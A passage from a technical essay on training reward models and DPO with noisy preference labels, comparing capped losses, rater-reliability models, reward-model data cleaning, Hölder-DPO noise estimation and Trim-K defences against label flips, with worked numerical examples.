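Meng, Zhao and Jiang (2015), in *What Objective Does Self-paced Learning Indeed Optimize?*, found the same link through self-paced learning, a method that trains on easy examples first and adds harder ones by raising a parameter λ in stages. They proved that, for a fixed λ, its all-or-nothing version minimises a loss capped at λ, and that alternating between selecting examples and refitting the model never raises the total capped loss.

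A smooth cap is a filter with partial weights. If it turns the loss ℓ into F(ℓ), it multiplies each judgement's gradient by F′(ℓ). For the capping transformation this weight is p^(t−1), where p is the probability the model gives the judgement. At t = 2, a judgement with a probability of 10% has its gradient reduced to a tenth.

A cap drops every judgement whose loss exceeds the threshold, while the trimmed loss drops a fixed number. The trimmed loss dates from 1984. *Outlier-robust neural network training* (2023) applies it to networks that predict numbers, and discards the 10% of examples with the largest current losses. If ten labels in 1,000 comparisons were flipped, that rule would discard at least 90 correctly labelled comparisons. Neither method removes wrong labels with small losses. *Regularly Truncated M-estimators for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2023) therefore holds the loss constant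 above a threshold and uses a robust loss below it.

### How a one-off filter can lose a good judgement

Suppose a developer wants to improve a reward model that gives a response w₁ points if it is accurate and w₂ points per paragraph. The model starts with w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1. One rater correctly chose an accurate response over an inaccurate one that is three paragraphs longer. With the starting weights, that judgement has a margin of −3 and a loss of 3.05. In all the other pairs, the two responses are equally long, and raters choose the accurate one 80% of the time.

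Filtering out every judgement with a starting loss above 2 removes the surprising one. Training on the rest raises w₁ to log 4, or 1.39, but leaves the length weight w₂ at 1 because no remaining pair differs in length. The trained model still scores the long, inaccurate response 1.6 points higher.

If the developer keeps all the data and truncates the loss at 2, the surprising judgement has no gradient at first. But once w₁ passes 1.15, the judgement's loss drops below 2 and its gradient pulls w₂ down. The model ranks the pair correctly when w₂ is below about 0.46.

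An excluded judgement isn't always readmitted. If raters had chosen the accurate response only 73% of the time, w₁ would have stopped at 1.0 and the judgement would have stayed excluded. A smooth cap is safer here, because at t = 2 it would have given the judgement a small weight of 0.045 from the start.

Changing the list during training can also do harm. Once a network has memorised a flipped label, the loss on that label is small and the cap no longer limits its influence. In the earlier example, where the reward model learned to favour tables, no judgement had a large loss by the end of training. A second rater's opinion on those ten pairs would probably have exposed the errors.

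### What each kind of filter needs

A cap works with one anonymous label per pair. Most filters need more.

| Filter | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | Several judgements of the same pair | Mistakes that most raters share |
| Gold questions | Rater identities and comparisons with known answers | Occasional slips by careful raters |
| Estimated rater ability | Rater identities and enough judgements from each rater | Occasional slips by careful raters |
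| Detection by a model | Other trained models, or an extra training run | Mistakes that the models share |

Keeping only the pairs on which all raters agree removes most random flips. If three raters judge a clear-cut pair and each has a 10% chance of a flip, they agree 73% of the time, and the label they agree on is wrong about once in 730 cases. But the same rule discards most close pairs, so the model learns little about small differences in quality. When raters split 60 to 40 on a pair, three of them agree only 28% of the time.

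Gold questions are comparisons whose answer the organiser already knows, mixed in with the real ones. If raters must get at least eight of ten right, someone who guesses passes 5% of the time, and someone who is right 90% of the time passes 93% of the time. The questions have to be easy enough to have an undisputed answer, so they mainly detect inattention. Matters of taste may have no undisputed answers.

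### Estimating how reliable each rater is

Organisers can also estimate reliability from the ordinary judgements. Li, Endo and Kashima, in *Label Aggregation for Crowdsourced Triplet Similarity Comparisons*, added a number for each rater to STE and t-STE, and called the results Crowd-STE and Crowd-tSTE. In the STE version, rater l's margin on a triplet is

z = w_l (b² − a²),

where w_l is the rater's ability, a the distance between the two objects the rater called similar, and b the distance to the third object. Suppose a rater contradicts the embedding by a gap of 5 in squared distance. With an ability of 1, the judgement pulls on that gap with a weight of 0.99. With an ability of 0.2, the weight is 0.15. A rater with an ability of zero has no influence, because the model treats that rater's answers as coin flips. Some versions also estimate how difficult each object is to judge. CrowdBT,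 from 2013, models the ability of raters who make pairwise comparisons.

Li and colleagues collected 20 labels for each of 20,000 triplets of food pictures and did the same for pictures of scenes. Individual raters supplied between 50 and 19,950 labels. Li and colleagues trained the models on a small part of this data and tested whether they predicted the majority label from all 20 raters. With 5% of the triplets and five labels for each, Crowd-tSTE was right 81.6% of the time on food and t-STE 76.9%. With 20% of the triplets, the scores were 87.3% and 84.4%.

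Accounting for the raters' ability helped most when labels were scarce. On a second test, which measured whether pictures from the same category ended up close together, the ability models did slightly worse on food with 20% of the triplets, although Li and colleagues write that their models always came out ahead. Collecting ten labels per triplet instead of five typically improved accuracy by only about one percentage point.

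These models still use the logistic loss. They reduce the influence of a rater who is often wrong, but a careless answer from a usually reliable rater keeps nearly its full weight. A cap is better at limiting the influence of that careless answer and worse at handling a rater who is often wrong, so there is good reason to use both. These models can also give a low ability score to a careful rater with unusual taste.

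### Reward models as filters

Most public preference datasets for language models contain little that such methods can use, so developers often use other models to check the labels. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. They trained Llama3-8B with DPO on each cleaned dataset and scored its responses with a separate reward model. The table gives the average scores for some of the methods.

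| Cleaning method | Anthropic HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Six public reward models vote, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Six public reward models vote, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| GPT-4o judges, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Models trained on the same data, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |

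The method in the last row is the closest to a cap. Yeh and Li trained eight reward models on the dataset itself, averaged their margins for each pair and removed the pairs with the lowest averages. This helped a little on three datasets and hurt on UltraFeedback. Voting by six outside models helped on all four, which suggests that outside information matters more than deleting pairs. But the scoring probably overstates this method's benefit, because reward models both chose the data and judged the results.

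Removing the flagged pairs worked better than reversing their labels. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, training with reversed labels gave half the score of training on the uncleaned data. Yeh and Li read 50 flagged pairs from HelpSteer2 and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products without any product data. Reversing a label doesn't fix a poor prompt. Some of the recorded labels were also right, and reversing those makes them wrong.

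They recommend removing 20–30% of the data, but their results support this only loosely. On UltraFeedback, removing 10% by the method in the last row lowered the score to 3.99, and removing 40% lowered it to 3.73. These datasets also have no ground truth, so nobody can say how many of the removed labels were wrong.

Cleaning also helped some losses that already allow for noise. With the six-model vote, the score for robust DPO rose on every dataset, for example from 4.24 to 5.39 on Anthropic HH. The benchmark left out SymPO and Hölder-DPO but included KTO, which judges responses one at a time with a loss that levels off. KTO's score rose by between 0.03 and 0.36 on three datasets and fell by 0.46 on PKU-SafeRLHF, so a filter may add less when the loss already limits the influence of bad examples.

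### Using a capped loss to find wrong labels

Hölder-DPO can serve as a filter as well as a training loss. Fujisawa and colleagues train a model with it, calculate the probability p that the model gives each recorded choice, and estimate the noise rate ε. They then flag the εN judgements with the lowest p, where N is the number of judgements in the dataset.

Estimating ε without any clean labels sounds impossible, but the redescending loss makes it feasible. If flipped labels have almost no influence, the model fits only the correct share of the data, 1 − ε. Fujisawa and colleagues multiply the model's probabilities by an extra factor ξ and find the value that matches the data best. That value should be close to 1 − ε. In the form their algorithm uses, the estimate simplifies to

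ε ≈ 1 − (average of p)(average of p^γ)/(average of p^(1+γ)),

where γ is Hölder-DPO's parameter. (They print a minimum with zero where they need a maximum, which would make every estimate zero.)

The formula is exact if all correct labels have the same p and all flipped labels have a p of zero. It is inaccurate when the model is less certain. Suppose 40% of the labels are flipped and γ is 2. If the model gives correct labels a probability of 0.9 and flipped ones 0.1, the estimate is 35%. If it gives them 0.7 and 0.3, the estimate is only 18%.

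That would explain why the estimate in the sentiment experiment was accurate up to a true noise rate of 20% and then levelled off. Fujisawa and colleagues attribute this to the model itself, which gets slightly worse as the noise increases. On Golden HH, where the two responses in a pair are easy to tell apart, the estimates were almost perfect even with 40% of the labels flipped.

The choice of γ matters too. The next table applies the published estimates and precision (the share of flagged labels that were flipped) to the 10,000 sentiment pairs, 4,000 of which had flipped labels.

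| γ | Estimated noise | Precision | Flips found | Correct labels lost | Flips among the labels kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 64% | 1,610 | 893 | 32% |
| 2 | 24% | 93% | 2,204 | 169 | 24% |
| 4 | 31% | 89% | 2,745 | 338 | 18% |
| 6 | 41% | 83% | 3,434 | 689 | 10% |
| 8 | 44% | 79% | 3,443 | 937 | 10% |

With the usual setting, γ = 2, the filter is conservative and leaves almost half of the flipped labels in place. With γ = 6, it finds most of them, but a developer who didn't know the true noise rate would have no obvious reason to choose that value.

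Fujisawa and colleagues then used Phi-2 to apply the method to the original Anthropic HH labels and estimated that about 25% were contaminated. This rough figure agrees with some earlier estimates. Flipped labels that the model has partly learned push the estimate down, while near-ties with unflipped labels push it up. For example, if half of the pairs have a p of 0.95 and the other half a p of 0.6, the formula with γ = 2 gives 9% contamination even when no label is flipped.

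After removing the flagged pairs, they trained again with several methods, and win rates improved for all of them. Plain DPO and Dr. DPO on the cleaned data both beat Hölder-DPO on the original data. In their view, a robust loss adds little once the bad labels are gone, and the model then learns better with a simpler loss. The gradient weights are consistent with this explanation, because a cap also limits the weight of correct judgements that the model has yet to learn from, and that drawback is harder to justify once most of the flipped labels are gone.

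Some of the gain from filtering may not come from removing flipped labels. Fujisawa and colleagues found that many of the removed examples had prompts a language model should refuse, and that both responses supplied the information anyway, so neither label would have been right.

The order of the two steps matters because a model trained with the logistic loss has partly fitted the wrong labels, which makes them stand out less. Capping first makes them easier to find, and after filtering, the final model can be trained with a loss that lets it learn from surprising judgements. This requires a second training run. If the filter leaves many flips behind, as it did in the sentiment task with γ = 2, a mild cap is still worthwhile in that run.

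### Removing the pairs that could do most damage

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* introduced Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K in October 2026 to defend against someone who deliberately flips up to K labels. Neither method tries to detect wrong labels. Before training, Trim-K removes the K pairs with the largest β‖v‖, where v is the difference between the two responses' features. In log-linear DPO, flipping a pair's label changes its gradient by this fixed amount. The recorded label doesn't affect which pairs are removed, because reversing it changes only the sign of v.

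Soft-Trim-K keeps these pairs but reduces their weight. The pair ranked r, counting from the largest, has a weight of exp(−(K + 1 − r)/τ) for r up to K, and all other pairs have a weight of 1. In the main experiment, with K = 48,000 and τ = 20,000, the top pair kept 9% of its weight and the pair ranked 48,000th kept practically all of it. (This τ is unrelated to the threshold in gradient clipping.)

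Trim-K removes labels based on how different the two options are, while a cap limits a label's influence based on how strongly it disagrees with the model. The earlier example shows the difference. The model has a single weight on length, and the ten flipped pairs differ by 100 sentences while the 990 correct ones differ by only one. If the weight starts at zero, every margin is zero, so a cap treats all the labels alike. Together, the flipped labels pull slightly harder than the correct ones because their differences in length are so much larger, and under the sigmoid loss the weight gets stuck at about −0.002. Trim-K with K = 10 removes exactly those ten pairs, and the model learns the right preference. But if all 1,000 pairs differ by the same amount, Trim-K cannot tell which to remove, whereas a cap can still suppress the flipped labels once the model is confident about the rest.

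The theory compares the gradient after trimming with the one that DPO would have on the full, clean dataset. It splits the difference into two parts:

- The bias from discarding good data, which exists even if nobody has flipped a label.
- The effect of the flips that survive, which is at most Kδ/(N − K), where δ is the largest impact among the pairs that remain.

In the length example with β = 1, ten flips could shift the average gradient by 1.0 without a defence. After trimming, any ten flips among the remaining pairs could shift it by only 0.01. The bias is larger, about 0.5 at a weight of zero, because the ten long pairs, correctly labelled, would have supplied half the pull towards length.

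The paper also gives a limit on the bias that needs only the impact scores. This limit is Kδ plus the sum of the K largest scores, all divided by N, which is 1.01 here. It can never be smaller than the shift that K flips could cause in plain DPO, because that shift is at most the sum of the K largest scores divided by N. The guarantee therefore limits the damage but doesn't prove that trimming is better than doing nothing.

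The experiments used 160,000 pairs of Reddit responses from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset and a log-linear model on fixed text features. Each noisy version of the dataset had 30% of its labels flipped. The table shows the KL divergence between each trained model and the one that DPO learned from clean labels, so lower is better. "Largest impact" means that the pairs with the highest scores had their labels flipped, and "targeted" means that an attacker chose which labels to flip to steer the model.

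| Method | Random flips | Largest impact | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| DPO with a penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with a penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Robust DPO | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |

Trim-K works very well when the flips occur in the pairs it is designed to trim. The remaining distance of 0.018 comes entirely from discarded data, since trimming the same pairs from a clean dataset gives the same distance. Trim-K makes hardly any difference against random flips, where robust DPO's noise correction is far better.

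Against the targeted flips, plain trimming did worse than no defence. It removed only 42% of the flipped pairs, leaving about a quarter of the remaining labels wrong, and it also deleted nearly 28,000 correct judgements. Adding a penalty for moving away from the reference model reduced the distance to 0.118. Most of that improvement came from the penalty, since DPO with the same penalty reached 0.130.

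Dr. DPO is the closest method to a capped loss in this comparison, because at these settings it has the same best fit over the whole dataset as the sigmoid loss. It was further from clean DPO than plain DPO was in all three columns. Under random flips this is weak evidence against capping, because the measure is closeness to DPO's probabilities, which a symmetric loss doesn't aim to reproduce. The result under targeted flips is more worrying, because the model may have learned the pattern in the flipped labels and then discounted the correct ones, as it may have with the flips that depended on response length.

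Trim-K also requires a value for K, and its guarantee holds only if K is at least the true number of flips. Setting K too high wastes good data. With no flips and K set to 48,000, Trim-K ended 0.018 away from clean DPO and Soft-Trim-K 0.007. The guarantee also covers only log-linear models, where a flip's effect stays fixed. In a test with a small neural network and 30% targeted flips, recalculating the scores every 500 steps reduced Trim-K's distance only from 0.297 to 0.294, still worse than plain DPO's 0.213.

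## What is lost by capping?

A capped loss reduces the influence of judgements that are unlikely under the model, including correct labels that the model has not learned yet and honest answers from raters with unusual tastes. Capping also changes the scale of the fitted scores, even when every label is correct.

### Overstated preferences

Suppose many raters vote on one pair, a share ε of them dissents from the majority, and the model is free to choose the margin. Let p be the probability the model gives to the majority's choice. Each majority vote pulls the margin up with a weight of p^(t−1)(1 − p), and each dissenting vote pulls it down with a weight of (1 − p)^(t−1)p. The margin settles where the two sides balance:

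(1 − ε)p^(t−1)(1 − p) = ε(1 − p)^(t−1)p.

Rearranging gives [p/(1 − p)]^(2−t) = (1 − ε)/ε. Since log[p/(1 − p)] is the margin,

z = log[(1 − ε)/ε]/(2 − t).

The fitted margin equals the log-odds of the votes at t = 1, is twice as large at t = 1.5, and is infinite at t = 2. *A Tunable Loss Function for Robust Classification* (Sypherd, Diaz and colleagues, 2019) proved the equivalent result for the α-losses, where the fitted margin is α times the log-odds and α = 1/(2 − t).

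If 85% of raters prefer A, the logistic loss gives a margin of 1.73, which corresponds to a predicted 85% choosing A. At t = 1.5, the margin is 3.47 and the prediction is 97%. At t = 2, a larger margin always lowers the expected loss, so its final size depends on when training stops or on limits built into the model rather than on the votes. This is why symmetric losses recover the order of the rewards but not their size. Nishimori and colleagues point out that no symmetric loss allows class probability estimation, which means that the choice probabilities cannot be recovered from the best fit.

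The sizes of the margins matter when a developer optimises a language model against the reward model, because a habit learned in training affects many prompts at once. Suppose that writing longer answers raises the true reward by 0.2 on each of three prompts and lowers it by 1 on a fourth, so the total falls by 0.4. If a symmetric loss has pushed all four margins to a size of 6, the same habit appears to raise the total by 12. The proof that the right order is enough to improve a policy does not rule this out, because it assumes the policy can adjust the probability of each response separately.

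If choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and the reward model can represent the true rewards, a cap with t below 2 stretches every margin by the same factor. Multiplying the learned rewards by 2 − t undoes this. Without the correction, training at t = 1.5 has the same effect on the best policy as halving β.

Stretching can help even when the dissent comes from random flips. If everyone prefers A but 10% of the labels are flipped, the logistic loss predicts 90% agreement and a cap with t = 1.5 predicts 98.8%, which is closer to the true 100%. Bondugula and colleagues measured calibration error, the gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, for image classifiers trained with 40% random label noise. Replacing ordinary cross-entropy with generalised cross-entropy, the capped loss, reduced the error from 33.5% to 8.6% on FashionMNIST and from 25.3% to 13.0% on CIFAR-10,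 but raised it from 6.1% to 37.2% on CIFAR-100.

A loss can be capped without distorting the probabilities. The Brier score, (1 − p)², never exceeds 1, and its gradient weight, 2p(1 − p)², vanishes for implausible labels. Its expected value is still lowest when p equals the majority's share of the votes. Hölder-DPO's training loss reduces to the Brier score when γ = 1. For other values of γ below 2, the fitted margin is the log-odds divided by 2 − γ, so the usual setting of γ = 2 loses the size of the preference, as t = 2 does. However, the Brier score reproduces the recorded votes, including the flipped ones. With 40% of labels flipped, γ = 1 scored lowest of the five settings that Fujisawa and colleagues tried.

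### Correct labels that the model learns late

At a given margin, a flipped label and a correct label that the model has not yet learned have the same gradient weight, so a cap that stops the model from learning flipped labels also slows its learning of correct ones. If training moves a margin in small steps proportional to its gradient weight, going from −6 to 0 takes about six times as long at t = 1.5 as under the logistic loss, and 59 times as long at t = 2.

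DPO largely avoids this delay at the start of training because every margin begins at 0. From there, a margin takes only a third longer to reach +2 at t = 2. Learning is slow only for pairs that training on other data has already pushed in the wrong direction.

Cho and colleagues trained a model with their method, GAPO, on data with 20% of the labels flipped at random. In the fifth of pairs that GAPO weighted least, 30.1% of the labels were flipped, so about 70% of the labels it held back most were correct. GAPO lowers the weight of pairs whose margins are fragile, so this figure does not apply directly to a cap. Losing such pairs may also do little harm. In a separate test, Cho and colleagues trained models with SimPO on different 30% subsets of the data. Models trained on the most fragile pairs scored 9.8 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 12.8 for a random subset and 13.8 for the most stable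 pairs.

Slow learning is best known from image classification. Zhang and Sabuncu proposed generalised cross-entropy in 2018 as a compromise because models were hard to train with mean absolute error (the t = 2 case). Bondugula and colleagues found that models trained with generalised cross-entropy still learned slowly on complex datasets at the suggested default of t = 1.7.

The number of classes probably explains much of this. An untrained network choosing among 100 classes gives the correct one a probability of about 1%, and at t = 1.7 the cap leaves only 4% of the usual gradient. A comparison has two options, so the correct one starts at 50% and about 61% of the gradient remains. The problem is therefore smaller for preference data than the early results on images suggest.

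### Starting points and remedies

A capped loss is also non-convex. Below a margin of log(t − 1), its slope flattens as the disagreement grows, so the total loss can have several low points, and the starting point determines which one training reaches. For a linear model, Sypherd and colleagues proved convexity for t above 1 only by assuming the weights stay small.

The earlier example with a single weight on length, where ten flipped labels rival 990 correct ones, has two such outcomes. At t = 2, training from a weight of zero gets stuck near −0.002, which gives the wrong preference, while training from 0.003 keeps raising the weight and reaches a much lower loss.

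One remedy is to train with the logistic loss first and switch to the capped loss later. The warm-up moves correct labels out of the region where the cap would keep them from affecting training, but a long warm-up also gives a network time to memorise flipped labels. It can also leave the model at a poor starting point. In the length example, the logistic fit leaves the weight just below zero, and the capped loss then lowers it to −0.002.

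Raising t gradually is a smoother version of the same idea. As t goes from 1.1 to 2, the margin at which a judgement has the most influence on training moves from −2.3 to 0. Training therefore corrects strong disagreements early on and gives them less and less weight later. The schedule has to finish before the model starts to memorise individual labels, which is hard to detect without clean data.

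Mixed losses need no schedule. With the constants that Nishimori and colleagues used for ROPO, a judgement at a margin of −6 has a weight of 0.26, compared with 1.0 at a margin of 0. The model can still learn at a reasonable speed from a correct label when its prediction is badly wrong, but a flipped label at that margin gets the same weight.

Bondugula and colleagues remove the non-convexity by changing how the model turns scores into probabilities, with a conversion matched to each value of t. Their version converged faster than generalised cross-entropy at t = 1.7. But changing the conversion also removes the cap. Although the loss is still bounded as a function of the probability, it is convex and grows without limit as a function of the margin, so a label that the model strongly contradicts keeps its full weight.

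Even so, with 40% noise its accuracy was within 1.3 points of generalised cross-entropy on all four datasets where both losses were tuned, and 1.2 to 10.3 points above cross-entropy. Some of the benefit credited to capping in image classification may therefore come from something else. These scores come from the training epoch with the best validation accuracy, which protects every loss against memorising wrong labels late in training.

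### Performance on clean data

In the digit experiment by Nishimori and colleagues, with no labels flipped, the capped ramp loss scored 92.2% and the logistic loss 89.8%. The standard deviations over five runs were 0.7 and 1.0 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. This suggests that slow learning is not a serious handicap for comparisons, since it should have made the capped loss do worse. The unhinged loss scored 77.7%, but this isn't evidence against capping because that loss has no cap.

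The test favored capped losses in two ways. Even the "clean" labels contained errors from the Bradley–Terry draws. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so the test could not detect overstated preferences.

Bondugula and colleagues found that generalised cross-entropy scored between 0.3 points below and 1.2 points above cross-entropy on images without added noise. But they tuned the cap for each dataset from a range that went down to t = 1.09, where the loss is almost the same as cross-entropy. The result therefore shows that a well-chosen cap reduces accuracy little, but doesn't show that this holds for a strong cap.

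Capping loses statistical precision, which matters when the sizes of the rewards matter. On data that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the logistic loss gives the most precise estimates from a large sample. One example is a model with a single weight, whose true value is 1, fitted to equal numbers of pairs that differ by one unit and by three units. After the estimates are rescaled by 2 − t, a fit at t = 1.1 needs only 1% more judgements than the logistic loss for the same precision, but a fit at t = 1.5 needs twice as many. The cap stretches the margins, so the pairs that differ by three units have very little influence on the fit, although they hold most of the information about the weight's size.

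### A consistent minority

When 15% of votes on a pair contradict the rest, it is impossible to tell from the votes alone whether those raters were careless or wanted something else. Suppose 85% of raters prefer concise answers, 15% prefer detailed ones, and a single reward model is trained on their votes. A developer then optimises a language model against this reward model with β = 1, starting from a model that writes both kinds equally often. Under the logistic loss, the optimised model writes detailed answers 15% of the time, matching the share of raters who prefer them. At t = 1.5 the share of detailed answers falls to 3%, and at t = 2 it approaches zero.

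This comparison makes the logistic loss look better than it is at the settings developers often use. With β = 0.1, as in the language-model experiments by Nishimori and colleagues and by Fujisawa and colleagues, a fully optimised policy would write a detailed answer about once in 34 million responses even without a cap. A single reward model serves two groups poorly whatever the loss.

The harm is more specific to capping when the model could have learned what the minority wants. For example, the 15% of judgements that favour detail might all concern medical questions, where detail matters. A model that has already learned to prefer concise answers everywhere, with a margin of 3, gives these judgements a margin of −3. Their weight is 0.95 under the logistic loss, 0.21 at t = 1.5 and 0.05 at t = 2. The model therefore starts learning the exception about 5 times more slowly at t = 1.5 and 21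 times more slowly at t = 2, and training may end before it has learned it.

Sypherd and colleagues showed in two simulations that protecting against noise can conflict with learning from rare examples. They trained linear classifiers on two groups of points with t at about 0.46, 1 and 1.75, and averaged the results of 100 runs. When one class had 98 examples and the other had two, the classifier with the lowest t came closest to the best boundary for balanced data. When they flipped 20% of the labels in one class, the classifier with the highest t came closest. Values of t below 1 make the loss steeper than the logistic loss, so they increase the influence of both rare examples and mislabeled ones.

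The experiments with capped losses on language models do not measure this harm. They score each model against one set of labels or one automatic judge, so a model that serves a minority worse can still score higher. The harm could be large, since most of the hand-sorted disagreements in *Diverging Preferences* came from vague prompts and differences in taste.

The best response is to separate the groups before capping. If the data include rater identities, a developer can fit a reward model for each group and apply the cap only to judgements that are implausible for that group. Without them, the developer can use a mild cap and rescale the rewards, which at least keeps the 85:15 split visible in the scores.

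### A biased majority

Capping also reinforces an error that most raters share, because it reduces the influence of the raters who are right. If 70% of raters choose a long, poor answer over a short, good one, the logistic loss gives the poor answer a margin of 0.85. At t = 1.5 the margin is 1.69, and at t = 2 it grows for as long as training continues. Rescaling the rewards removes the exaggeration but leaves the poor answer ahead.

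This may be why Dr. DPO, a close relative of capping, did worse than plain DPO at high rates of length-dependent flips in the experiment by Cho and colleagues. Afzali and colleagues found a similar pattern with methods that have no cap. They trained Llama-2-7B on UltraFeedback data in which 30% of the labels followed a bias towards longer responses. The trained models' answers to 150 prompts had the following average lengths:

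| Method | Effect on confidence | Tokens, 30% biased | Tokens, 50% biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative DPO | Lowers it | 366 | 361 |
| DPO | None | 407 | 418 |
| Robust DPO | Raises it | 450 | 472 |

Like a cap, robust DPO increases confidence in whatever most of the labels favour, and it produced the longest answers. This is only indirect evidence for the mechanism, because Afzali and colleagues did not test a capped loss. With 30% biased labels, GPT-4 preferred robust DPO's answers to those of the model before preference training 57% of the time. For DPO, the figure was 36%. A developer who relied on GPT-4's judgements would have chosen the method with the strongest length bias.

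Correcting a shared bias requires information beyond the votes. Afzali and colleagues assume a small extra dataset for each known bias, so their method cannot correct a bias that nobody has thought of. In their single-bias tests, this dataset had 40–50% biased labels. They first train the model to show the bias whenever a special marker appears in the prompt. In the main training, a judgement gets less weight if the biased version of the model would also have predicted it, and more weight if it goes against the bias. With 30% biased labels, the model's answers averaged 363 tokens, and GPT-4 preferred them 49% of the time.

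### Choosing the cap without clean labels

The drawbacks of capping grow steeply as t increases, whereas much of the protection is already there at small values of t. The next table uses the 85% majority from above and the one-weight model from the discussion of clean data.

| t | Cap | Weight of a judgement at −6 | Prediction for an 85% majority | Judgements needed, logistic = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
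| 1 | None | 0.998 | 85% | 1 |
| 1.1 | 10 | 0.55 | 87% | 1.01 |
| 1.3 | 3.3 | 0.16 | 92% | 1.2 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 0.05 | 97% | 2.0 |
| 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.015 | 99.7% | 3.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.0025 | Approaches 100% | Size not recoverable |

If the sizes of the rewards matter, a value around 1.3 is a reasonable starting point, because it removes five sixths of the weight of a wildly implausible label and distorts an honest split only moderately. If only the order of the rewards matters and the errors are probably random, a value near 2 has the better guarantee. Sypherd and colleagues found that the best value in most of their applications was between about 0.75 and 1.9, which is too wide a range to settle the choice.

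Noisy held-out data can narrow it down. If a share ε of the held-out labels is flipped at random, a model with a true accuracy of a has a measured accuracy of

(1 − 2ε)a + ε.

The better model therefore still has the higher expected score. Bondugula and colleagues tuned their losses this way, choosing among eight settings on validation data as noisy as the training data. But the noise shrinks the gaps between models. With 25% of labels flipped, true accuracies of 70% and 68% become 60% and 59%, and with 2,000 held-out pairs each measurement has a standard error of about 1.1 points, slightly more than the remaining gap.

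The comparison should use ranking accuracy, because the logistic loss on noisy labels favours models that reproduce the noise. Neither measure corrects for a shared bias, because the model that has learned the bias most fully gets the best score.

For Hölder-DPO, Fujisawa and colleagues acknowledge that the best γ may vary between tasks. With 40% of the comparisons flipped, their sentiment scores barely differed between γ = 2 and γ = 8, which suggests the exact choice matters little for training once γ is large enough. The estimated noise rate was much more sensitive to γ. It kept rising with γ and did not level off at the true rate, so a developer could not have found the best γ by looking for a stable estimate.

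A high γ also makes the result depend more on where a pair's margin starts. Above γ = 2, the training loss can push a pair further in the wrong direction even when most of its labels are right. At γ = 6, this happens to a pair with 85% correct labels if its margin starts below −0.43. DPO training starts margins at 0, above that threshold, but training on other pairs can push a margin below it. The best setting in the sentiment task, where the remaining pairs were clear-cut, is therefore a risky default for data with many near-ties.

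A hard threshold is easier to interpret. Holding the loss constant above λ discards every judgement that the model gives a probability below e^(−λ). In the 85:15 example, the dissenting votes have a loss of 1.90 under the logistic fit. A threshold of 1.5 would discard them all, and nothing would then stop the margin from growing. A threshold of 3 would keep them and discard only judgements with a probability below 5%. The developer has to decide how small a group of dissenting raters the model should still learn from, and can't determine this from the noise rate alone.
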